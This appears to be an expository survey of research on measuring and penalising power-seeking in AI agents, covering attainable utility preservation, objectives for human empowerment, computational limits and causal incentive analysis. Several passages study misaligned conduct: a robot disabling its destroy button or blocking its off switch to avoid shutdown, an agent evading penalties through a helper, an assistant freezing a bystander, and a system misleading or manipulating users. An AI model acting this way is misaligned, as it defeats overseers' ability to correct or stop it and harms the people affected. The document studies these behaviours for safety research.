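When a measure of power is part of an agent's objective, the agent acts on the measure's value in every situation it meets, including ones its designers didn't anticipate. The measure therefore can't be restricted to environments that satisfy its assumptions, as a theorem about power can. Researchers have tried penalising agents for changing their own power and rewarding them for preserving or increasing people's power.

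### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that designers often get a reward function wrong and correct it once they see the results. Turner points out that the correction is futile if the agent has already made the right goal unachievable. For example, a designer who forgot to include a vase in the reward can add it later, but this won't help if the robot has already broken the vase.

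Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent some auxiliary reward functions besides its main one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted reward the agent could collect under the i-th auxiliary function if it took action a in state s. AUP compares this with the value after a baseline action a₀, usually doing nothing, and penalises the difference. With the scaling that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as one natural choice, the agent maximises

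R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀)

where R is the main reward and a higher λ makes the agent more cautious. The auxiliary rewards must be positive for this scaling to work.

Suppose that doing nothing leaves a robot with attainable values of 10 and 6 on two auxiliary goals, and that it has three ways to proceed with its cleaning.

| Action | Main reward | Attainable values | Penalty | Total if λ = 1 |
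|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock over the vase on the way | 1.0 | 4 and 6 | 6/16 | 0.63 |
| Go round the vase | 0.9 | 9.5 and 6.5 | 1/16 | 0.84 |
| Take over the household's electricity | 1.2 | 18 and 10 | 12/16 | 0.45 |

The robot takes over the electricity when there is no penalty or when λ is below about 0.44. Above that value, it goes round the vase.

The last row shows that AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, which is why it matters for power-seeking. The average of the attainable values is close to POWER, but AUP takes the absolute change in value for each goal before adding them up. An action that changed the values from 10 and 6 to 6 and 10 would leave the average at 8 but still incur a penalty of 8/16.

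Turner and his co-authors tested variants of AUP on a range of gridworlds, and the results compared favourably with those of a method that preserves the agent's ability to reach states. Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards could be random. An agent that preserved its ability to pursue arbitrary goals behaved conservatively and still did its job, though those goals contained no information about what the designer cared about. This makes sense if irreversible damage tends to change what the agent can achieve on many goals at once, because even a handful of random goals would then include some that the damage affects.

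### From gridworlds to SafeLife

These gridworlds had one possible side effect per level, and it happened immediately. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. Its levels are randomly generated, with many kinds of cell and opportunities for damage, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically over time. According to the paper, applying AUP to environments with such large, changing state spaces would require further research.

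*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) extended this work to SafeLife the following year. Random auxiliary rewards were no longer practical there. If every possible screen has its own random reward, learning the reward for one screen doesn't help the agent predict the reward for the next, and the agent could never see enough screens to estimate the best attainable value.

The experimenters therefore let an agent explore at random and used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network compressed each observation to a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The experimenters then compared an agent trained on the game's reward alone with one also trained to preserve how much auxiliary reward it could obtain. The second agent avoided many of the side effects with modest overhead, although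 nobody had chosen the auxiliary reward to be informative about side effects.

This is one of the few cases in which a measure related to POWER has been used outside the gridworld and still changed an agent's behaviour as intended. But it used estimates instead of exact values, and one learned goal instead of a varied set. One goal may be enough to discourage an agent from wrecking the board, since most damage changes that goal's estimated value. It is a very limited measure of power, though, because the agent isn't penalised for gaining abilities that don't affect that value.

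*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* goes further by allowing any scoring function in place of the attainable values. Its method adjusts λ while the system runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This method could work for systems too complex to compute attainable values for. However, the guarantee is about outcomes, and the score need not measure power.

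### Doing nothing, and building a helper

AUP requires a designer to choose a baseline action. This is easy for a robot standing in a hall and much harder for one driving a car. Suppose the attainable values are 10 and 6 if the robot keeps steering, and 1 and 1 if it lets go of the wheel. If letting go is the baseline, the penalty for steering is (9 + 5)/2 = 7, while letting go and crashing has no penalty. A designer can choose a better baseline, such as pulling over, but a general world model doesn't come with one action labelled as harmless.

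Another objection is that an agent could avoid the penalty by acting through a helper, because the penalty covers only what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the robot builds a second robot that takes over the electricity to keep the kitchen clean, but leaves the first robot the same amount it would otherwise have had. The first robot's attainable values are still 10 and 6, so building the helper incurs no penalty. From then on, the helper behaves the same way whether the first robot acts or does nothing, so its effects appear in both values that the formula compares and cancel out.

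AUP would penalise an agent for building a helper that obeyed its every command, because such a helper would raise the agent's attainable values. The loophole therefore requires a helper that serves the agent's main goal without making the agent more capable. A gridworld agent that can only push boxes can't build one, but a capable agent in a rich environment might, and the penalty would give it a reason to. The obvious fix is to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but that requires defining what counts as a helper, which is the same problem as deciding whether a chatbot's copy on another machine is still the chatbot.

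### Measuring people's power instead

AUP measures the agent's own power, so people can lose power without the agent being penalized. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines an objective that refers to people's power directly. The robot in the paper has a world model, a list of goals that each person might have, and a model of how the person would act if they had each goal. It doesn't know or guess what anyone actually wants.

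A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the person is in the kitchen. The person's *capability* for a goal g, written C(s, g), is 1 if g already holds in state s. If it doesn't, and the interaction isn't over, the capability is

C(s, g) = γ × (the expected value of C in the next state)

which makes it the discounted probability that the person will reach the goal if they try. Heitzig and Potham then combine the goals into one number:

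individual power = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

Suppose a person in the hall might want to stay there or go to any of three rooms, and γ is close to 1. If they can reliably reach each room, they have log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt works only half the time, with no second try, and ζ is 2, they have log₂(1 + 3 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.81 bits.

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from axioms. Under one, adding an unreachable goal does not change the measured power, and under another, a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. The second axiom requires ζ to be greater than 1, and they argue that 2 is a natural value.

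Because capability depends on what a person would really do, nobody gets credit for a winning lottery ticket they have no way of picking. Unlike empowerment (the most information that actions can carry to later states), the measure can also exclude useless variety through its list of goals. Eight settings of an unimportant lamp add nothing if no goal on the list involves the lamp, but they add a lot if each setting has its own goal. Choosing goals therefore replaces choosing an encoding. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general, and warn that a badly chosen list or an inaccurate world model could lead the robot into "wishful thinking".

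For a group, they use

aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power)

where the sum runs over people and a higher ξ gives more protection to the weakest. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have an aggregate of 1 bit. If one has 4 bits and the other 0, the aggregate falls to −0.09. Taking a person's last bit is especially costly. If two people have 1 bit each, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to 0. With two other people instead of one, each would have to rise from 1 bit to more than 2.

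Under this formula, adding a person always lowers the aggregate, however well off that person is. This doesn't matter when the household is fixed, but it would matter for a robot whose actions affect how many people there are. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics in very large settings and don't resolve them.

The robot's objective combines aggregate power across future times and uncertain futures, with further parameters for patience, for evening out power over time and for avoiding risk. The axioms don't settle the values of these parameters. The robot is more likely to choose actions that score higher on this objective, but it doesn't always choose the best one, because the measure almost certainly misses something important about power.

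### What the robot would do in small games

Heitzig and Potham work out this objective's consequences in several tiny games. In one, the robot decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If the person is e^β times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option, the best number is about

(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six options, and the person gets what they want about 60% of the time. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

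In another game, a person wants the robot to do A or B but gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the person's capability is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot asks once. Heitzig and Potham also show that the robot would commit to predictable behaviour if it could, since people can plan better when they know how it will react.

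The shutdown game gives a less reassuring result. The robot can enable or disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. A person has more power while the robot is running, because it helps them. For most parameter values the robot disables the destroy button, since destruction would permanently end that help. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press one of the buttons or depends too heavily on the robot's help.

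An objective meant to protect people from losing power thus gives the robot a reason to protect itself, much as Omohundro's chess robot has one. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this and add that the robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries only it can understand. They say it might also mislead people about one another if accurate beliefs would make them cooperate less. They consider it debatable whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would produce them only when they raise its measure of human power, but this defence depends on how well the measure captures that power.

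Heitzig and Potham reason about small games with assumed human behaviour and did not train a robot. Their definitions require a finite world model in which no state can recur, so a model of a house has to include the time in each state. One can then compute everything exactly by backward induction, which starts from the final states, where each goal either holds or doesn't, and works back one step at a time. They leave scalable methods for larger world models to a follow-up paper.

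### What behaviour reveals about a goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity. Imagine an observer who knows that a person has one of N equally likely goals but not which one, and who watches the sequence of states X that follows. *Goal revelation* is the average amount of information that X gives the observer about the goal G. The main result is

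B(s) ≤ I(G; X) ≤ I(A → X) ≤ E(s)

E(s) is the person's empowerment, here measured over the whole sequence of states. I(A → X) is the directed information their actions carry to that sequence when they pursue their goals. This directed information is at least as large as goal revelation, because the goal affects the world only through the person's actions.

B(s) is a lower bound, calculated from individual power, on how much information outcomes give about a person's goal. If people usually attain their goals, an observer can guess a person's goal from which one came true, and Fano's inequality converts the accuracy of such guesses into the bound. Suppose a person has one of two equally likely goals and attains it with probability 0.9, whichever it is. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal and has at most 0.47 bits left after seeing the outcome, so B(s) is 0.53 bits.

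Under this result, B(s), which rises with individual power, must be smaller than empowerment, but individual power itself can be larger. In the paper's simulations, individual power averaged 1.23 bits and empowerment 0.59. The proof assumes that the state space is finite and visible to everyone, that the number of steps is limited, that at most one goal can come true, and that no goal is already met at the start.

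High empowerment guarantees nothing about the quantities below it. Suppose a person has four goals and three steps in which to act, and an assistant can set up their controls in two ways. In the first, the person controls seven switches but nothing that could achieve a goal. In the second, the switches do nothing, but the person can go straight to any goal.

| What responds to the person | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
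|---|---|---|---|
| Seven irrelevant switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The four goals | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step (including doing nothing), so there are 8³ = 512 possible sequences. With working goals there are only 13, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or never reach any. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and adding more switches or more steps would widen the gap without limit. The lamp problem therefore also occurs in an objective that an assistant might follow, where it leaves the person unable to do anything they want.

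Goal revelation isn't a safe substitute. If someone rewires the controls so that trying for either goal delivers the other, an observer who knows about the rewiring learns just as much about the person's goal from the outcome. In the example with two goals and a success rate of 0.9, revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of getting what they want falls to zero.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the measures agree when neither problem is present. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which the person takes one of eight actions and reaches one of five outcomes, any of which could be the goal. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 58% of environments, and goal revelation and B(s) did so in 42%. The measures' rankings of the states were correlated, but agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, which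 suggests that one measure may be a poor substitute for another in larger worlds.

Another lower bound on goal revelation, proposed for deployed systems, allows goals to overlap. It requires only the rate at which users attain their goals and the average number of goals each outcome satisfies, both of which can be calculated from labelled logs. But the bound can be positive even when users never get what they wanted, so an overseer who has the labels would do better to monitor the success rate directly.

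### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that protects only its user's power may reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in 5×5 gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each head for their own goal squares, and boxes can block their way. The researchers trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander.

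They measured effective empowerment, the version based on actual behaviour, and looked three steps ahead. They counted an assistant as *disempowering* the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment over a whole episode than with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives, for each type of assistant, the share of 100 random layouts in which it disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
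|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random when it estimated the user's empowerment, so it had less to gain from freezing the bystander. More capable assistants weren't always worse for the bystander.

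The experiments show convincingly that an assistant can harm a bystander without any goal concerning them, but the percentages are of little use for predicting what would happen outside the experiments. The program that generated the layouts put boxes next to the user's starting position so that the user needed help, and a five-by-five grid leaves little room for people to avoid each other. The percentages also depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant left the box there. This counts as disempowerment only because an assistant moving boxes at random would eventually have let the bystander out. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, the trained assistant left the bystander no worse off.

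Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 other layouts in which the ordinary empowerment-maximising assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected less reward as a result. The sum doesn't change when one person loses a bit of empowerment and the other gains one. Heitzig and Potham's formula would count this as a loss if the weaker person lost the bit, but it needs a list of possible goals for everyone the assistant might affect.

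### Training language-model assistants to empower users

In the most realistic test, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) trained language models to suggest code to programmers. They wanted the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

Calculating empowerment over all possible programs is infeasible, so the Empower method uses an upper bound. A programmer's next word can't carry more information about the future of the program than the word itself contains, and a word that a language model can easily predict contains little. Empower cuts a program at a random point and finds the longest continuation whose total probability under a language model is above some threshold. It then trains the assistant to suggest that continuation, without needing ratings from users.

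Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and tested them on 554 others, with a larger language model simulating the programmer. With Gemma-3-27B as the programmer, 17.6% of the problems were solved with help from a Llama-3.1-8B assistant trained with Empower, and 7.0% with the best alternative version of the same assistant. Empower performed best in all six combinations of assistant and simulated programmer, but its smallest lead was only 21.8% to 19.8%. In the abstract, Ellis and colleagues claim an average improvement of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning, but their tables show gains of about that size only for the Llama-3.1-8B assistant, for example from 9.7% to 28.2%. For the other two assistants, the largest gain over any fine-tuned version is about 107%.

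In a double-blind study, 18 people tried an Empower assistant and an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion, and 78% said they would prefer to use the Empower assistant. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from the Empower assistant. The Empower assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. The study used a probability threshold of about 6%, far below the 80% used in the simulations, so the two sets of results are for assistants tuned quite differently.

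People evidently liked an assistant that stopped sooner, but this is weak evidence about empowerment. The study compared a trained model with an untrained one, so the preference might be due to shorter suggestions or to the training data. The upper bound also implies only that predictable text can't have much influence on the rest of the program; unpredictable text may not have much either. A variable's name can be as hard to predict as the choice of algorithm, and an assistant trained this way would stop for both.

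## The cost of computing power in large or learned models

General results about power might be scarce because the mathematics is too hard, since Ellis and colleagues had to settle for an upper bound on influence. The plausibility of this explanation depends on whether the task is to state a definition, prove a theorem or compute a value.

Definitions are relatively easy to extend. Abel and colleagues stated one for every history-based environment with a finite interface, and POWER can be defined wherever each goal has a best achievable value. Size isn't much of an obstacle to proofs either, since Turner's webcam theorem covers 10¹⁹⁶ sequences of images without anyone listing them. Such theorems fail in irregular environments that contain no exact copies, and Tarsney proved that no complete ranking works for every goal distribution he allows. Getting around Tarsney's result requires a further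 assumption about goals, which better mathematics can't supply.

Computing a value is much harder, and here the size of the model matters a great deal.

### Thirty yes-or-no features

Suppose a model describes a house by 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether each lamp is on and each door is open. The model has 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. Estimating POWER requires solving the planning problem again for each sampled goal. The textbook method, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly updates each guess from the values of the states the agent could reach next. If γ is 0.99, it takes 459 rounds of updates to bring the error below 1% of the possible range.

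The table shows how long this takes for 10,000 sampled goals, assuming four deterministic actions and a computer that makes a billion updates a second.

| Yes-or-no features | States | Time for 10,000 goals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 19 seconds |
| 20 | about 1 million | 5 hours |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 228 days |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 640 years |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 670 million years |

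Thirty features are manageable, because a thousand such computers could divide up the goals and finish in under six hours. But each extra feature doubles the work, and a black-and-white image of only 10 × 10 pixels has 100 features.

Averaging over goals is the cheap part. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does the normalised value for each sampled goal. A quantity in that range has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the standard error of an average over N independent goals is at most

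0.5/√N

With 10,000 sampled goals, the standard error is at most 0.005, whether the model has three states or a billion. Sampling also works for the orbits in Turner's theorems. Thirty outcomes have about 2.7 × 10³² orderings, but 10,000 random orderings are enough to estimate the share that favours an action, with the same bound on the standard error. The estimate applies only to the sampled orbit, whereas the theorems cover every orbit.

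Planning also has to be accurate, and the accuracy required in large models can be very high. Suppose a very patient agent can settle in any state it can reach, and each state has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent can reach all of a billion states, its POWER is about one billionth below 1. If it can reach only half of them, its POWER is about two billionths below 1. Planning with a 1% error could not detect this difference. Goals about a few things, such as a clean kitchen, would give larger differences, but someone would have to choose those goals.

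### What the hardness results rule out

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that planning in a fully observed MDP is about as hard as any problem in this tractable class. Their result assumes that the input lists every state. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* points out that one can instead describe an MDP concisely, by its features and the effects of each action. The rules for a house with 30 features, for example, might fit on a page. According to *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems*, with very concise descriptions no method can always find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description.

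Partial observation makes planning harder even when the states are listed. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning for a limited number of steps is then PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no time limit, and few researchers expect anyone to find an efficient method. Planning is hard here because a plan must specify an action for every possible series of observations. With two possible observations at each step, a plan for 20 steps covers about a million situations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that unlimited calculation in advance probably wouldn't help, because an agent following the optimal policy would still need too much time or memory while acting.

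Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Similar results hold for partially observable environments with discounted or average rewards.

A discounted value can still be approximated. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9. Everything after the first 44 steps then carries less than 1% of the total weight, so a program can ignore it and search the finite number of plans for those 44 steps. The answer is therefore computable, although a brute-force search would never finish in practice, since each plan covers nearly 18 trillion situations if there are two possible observations. Whether the exact value lies above the threshold remains undecidable.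 *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), a survey, describes near-optimal discounted planning as undecidable too, which is too strong if "near-optimal" means within a fixed margin. No such cut-off is safe for average rewards, because the rewards from any fixed number of initial steps make no difference to the long-run average.

These results are about planning for a single goal. They carry over to POWER if we want a method that works for every goal distribution, because a distribution can put all its weight on one goal. They don't show that POWER is hard to compute for a particular broad distribution, since an average can be much easier to compute than its parts. For example, we know without planning for any goal that a very patient agent with uniformly distributed rewards has POWER close to 31/32 in Harris's maze of 31 cells. The results also cover only the worst case, and a real house may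 be far more regular than the environments that make planning hard.

### Settling for what an agent can actually do

The value of any policy found for a goal is a lower bound on the best value achievable for that goal, so averaging these values over goals gives a lower bound on POWER. But comparing two situations by their lower bounds can rank them wrongly if the planner missed something the agent could do in one of them.

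Turner and colleagues' modified POWER avoids the search for an optimal policy by using the policy an agent would actually produce for each goal. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that calculating the exact expected reward of a given small policy is hard under partial observation, but estimating it is easy. One draws a goal, gives it to the agent, runs the agent in the model and records the discounted reward. Repeating this 10,000 times gives a standard error of at most 0.005. If each run lasts 1,000 steps and the model takes a second to predict each step, the estimate for one situation takes 116 days on one machine, or about three hours on a thousand machines.

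If an agent accepts instructions, we can give it goals and observe what it does, without a full description of how it turns goals into behaviour. The measured power then depends on whether the agent tries to follow its instructions, so a language model that refuses half of them would score low even if it could carry them all out.

### Recovering a world model from an agent

All of this requires a world model that predicts the effects of actions. Zhu notes that people also use the term for video generators, but we can't use a generator that takes no actions as input to measure what an agent could bring about. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) is closer to what we need to measure power, because it trains a language model to simulate the environments in which language-model agents act.

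We might also get the model from the agent itself. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that someone who sees only how the agent responds to goals can recover it. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities don't change over time.
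- The agent can get from any state to any other and sees the state it is in.
- The agent always does the same thing given the same history and goal.
- For every goal built from sequences of at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

They don't assume that the agent plans or has consistent preferences. The last condition is also stronger than necessary because the proof uses only a small set of goals.

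The method is like finding out what someone believes by offering them bets. Suppose a robot fails to open the kitchen door one time in ten, and we want to estimate this rate. We tell the robot to try the door 100 times and let it choose between two goals: at most r failures, or more than r failures. The goals require different first actions, so we can see which one the robot chose. More than r failures is the better bet when r is 5, and at most r is better when r is 15. A perfect robot switches at r = 10, close to the typical number of failures, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 0.1.

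An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. For a transition with true probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P and δ are both 0.1, this is about 0.045 when n is 101 and about 0.0045 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have an accurate model if it meets the condition for very long sequences. But an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state reveals nothing useful about the probabilities.

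Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. The average error in the recovered probabilities was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of the sequences the agents could handle competently. This suggests that the exact conditions matter less than the proof implies, although the environment was tiny.

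### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of success, so with δ at 1/2 its choices could reveal nothing. For n attempts at a transition with probability p, the error is at most

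√( 2p(1 − p)L/n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ) )

With 100 attempts and p of 0.1, the bound is about 0.054 if δ is 0.1 and 0.079 if δ is 0.4.

Cifuentes also simplifies the bets. "At most ten failures in 100 attempts" covers an enormous number of possible sequences of successes and failures. For a deterministic agent, offering two definite sequences is enough. We could ask the robot to choose between one attempt that fails and k attempts that all succeed. The first has probability 0.1 and the second 0.9ᵏ, which is 0.109 for k = 21 and 0.098 for k = 22. A perfect robot therefore switches to the single failure at k = 22, and this switch alone places the failure rate between about 0.099 and 0.103.

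The extension to partial observation is weaker than it looks. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. An agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts, so it needs to know only which bet is better. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the theorem false.

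### What the recovered model lacks

Setting the bets requires an existing list of states, which a learned model doesn't provide. The method only fills in the probabilities of moving between those states. The number of probabilities is again a problem. The test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, but a house with 30 yes-or-no features and two actions has about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. Richens and colleagues leave scalable methods to future work.

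Cifuentes keeps the requirement that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is a more serious limitation for measuring power. The method relies on repeated attempts, so it excludes permanent shutdown and every other permanent loss. In the worlds that remain, a very patient agent has almost the same POWER in every state, since it can always get back to wherever it does best. The theorem therefore leaves out the cases in which power matters most to such an agent.

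Rare events are also a problem. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound of Richens and colleagues with n of 101 and δ of 0.1 is nearly 0.005, so the recovered model may omit the transition. This omission can matter a lot over a long period. A robot with a 0.001 risk of shutdown at each step has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, but a model without that risk predicts certain survival.

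Richens and colleagues also distinguish the real probabilities, which their method recovers, from the agent's own beliefs. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model. Predicting what the agent will try to do requires its beliefs, but working out what it could achieve requires the real probabilities. In either case, we still have to choose which goals to average over and find the best plan for each.

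### Incentives in causal diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a general result about instrumental goals that takes very little computation to apply. This is because it answers a weaker question, which is whether an agent could have a reason to influence a particular variable as a means to higher utility. The paper uses *causal influence diagrams*, which have an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects and mark the agent's decision and its utility.

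Suppose a cleaning robot can either start cleaning at once or first block its off switch. The owner then rates the kitchen, and the rating is the robot's utility. The arrows are:

- decision → robot stays on → clean kitchen → rating
- decision → clean kitchen
- decision → noise next door
- mud from the garden → clean kitchen

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through that variable to the utility.

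| Variable | Can the decision affect it? | Can it affect the rating? | Possible control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clean kitchen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise next door | Yes | No | No |
| Mud from the garden | No | Yes | No |

The test requires only knowledge of which variables the utility depends on, not probabilities, an optimal plan or a sample of goals. It also allows for variables the agent can't see. A diagram with 30 features has at most 435 arrows between them, even if the features describe billions of states, so a computer can check all the paths almost instantly.

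The drawback is that the test doesn't predict what the robot will do. Suppose that blocking the switch guarantees the robot stays on but takes time, so the kitchen gets a rating of 0.95 instead of 1, and that a robot switched off early gets 0. If the owner would switch off a robot that hasn't blocked the switch 10% of the time, cleaning at once gives 0.90 on average, so the robot blocks the switch. If the risk is 1%, cleaning at once gives 0.99 on average, so the robot leaves the switch alone.

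Under the formal definition, there is an incentive in both cases. An incentive exists if expected utility would change when the variable took the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else followed the actual decision. With a 1% risk, a robot that cleaned at once but stayed on as reliably as one that had blocked the switch would score 1 instead of 0.99. This gain of 0.01 is an incentive to stay on, even though it is too small to justify the time lost blocking the switch. If the risk were zero, there would be no gain and therefore no incentive, but the diagram would look the same.

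Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't compare the strength of incentives, that using it requires knowing the causal relations, and that relations that change over time are hard to express in diagrams. The result applies to a single decision, though choosing a whole policy can count as one. In a detailed model of the world, where almost everything affects almost everything else, the test would flag nearly every variable the agent can influence.

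Causal analysis of incentives is most useful for design. In one example, a system recommends posts to maximise clicks, and the posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. This causal path can give the system an incentive to manipulate the user. The path disappears if the system's reward instead comes from a separate model that predicts clicks from the user's original opinions. Developers can make a change like this without calculating how much power the system has.

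### Intentions and interventions

The same test applies to intentions. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose roughly that an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good, had it been guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't start the fire if he were going to get it anyway, but he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. By the same reasoning, a robot that resists shutdown so that it can fetch coffee intends to stay on. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend to affect a variable only if a path leads from its decision through that variable to its utility, which is the same condition as for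 a control incentive.

They also give a version that relies only on behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. This agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utility for agents that stay optimal under every such intervention and change their behaviour only when they gain by it. To find out whether a robot blocks its switch in order to stay on, an observer could guarantee that nobody will switch it off, make sure it knows this, and see whether it still blocks the switch. This test doesn't require a goal distribution or a planner, and it is applied to an actual system.

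Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the end of a level. In an earlier experiment, a trained agent kept heading for the end of the level even when the coin was placed directly in front of it. By this test, the agent was not going there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change its behaviour. Ward and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. It told the user to call for help and not to self-treat, but recommended aspirin once the user added that an ambulance was coming. By the same test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

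One of the paper's examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence most likely drew attention to the danger, but the test, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Changing a language model's prompt affects more than the outcome the change is supposed to hold fixed, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence about motive unless other wordings produce the same result.

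The full definition also becomes harder to apply as the number of outcomes grows. An agent may act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so an observer has to consider combinations of outcomes. Thirty outcomes have about a billion combinations, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible.

### A definition closer to intuition

Difficulty also affects which definitions researchers choose. The LessWrong post *Categorical-measure-theoretic approach to optimal policies tending to seek power* objects that Turner and colleagues define "most" goal distributions by counting within each orbit. It suggests that people would normally take "most" to refer to the whole space of goal distributions. Under that definition, one would choose a broad prior over goal distributions and ask how probable it is that one state has more POWER than another. The post calls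 this "closer to the intuition, albeit more difficult to work with mathematically".

Goal distributions can differ in infinitely many ways, and no uniform prior covers them all. A uniform prior on a line segment gives each half a probability of 1/2. On a square, it gives each quarter 1/4, and in 30 dimensions, cutting every dimension in half leaves each piece with about one billionth. With infinitely many dimensions, the probability of each piece falls to zero. According to the post, when a reviewer questioned Turner and colleagues' approach, they gave the lack of a uniform prior as one reason for it.

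The post proves that the new question is well defined. For a finite MDP, the set of goal distributions under which one state has more POWER than another is *measurable*, meaning that any prior over goal distributions gives the set a definite probability. The proof uses the fact that the optimal value for a given reward function is the largest of finitely many weighted sums of rewards. But the proof doesn't give the probability itself, and the two priors the author tried were disappointing.

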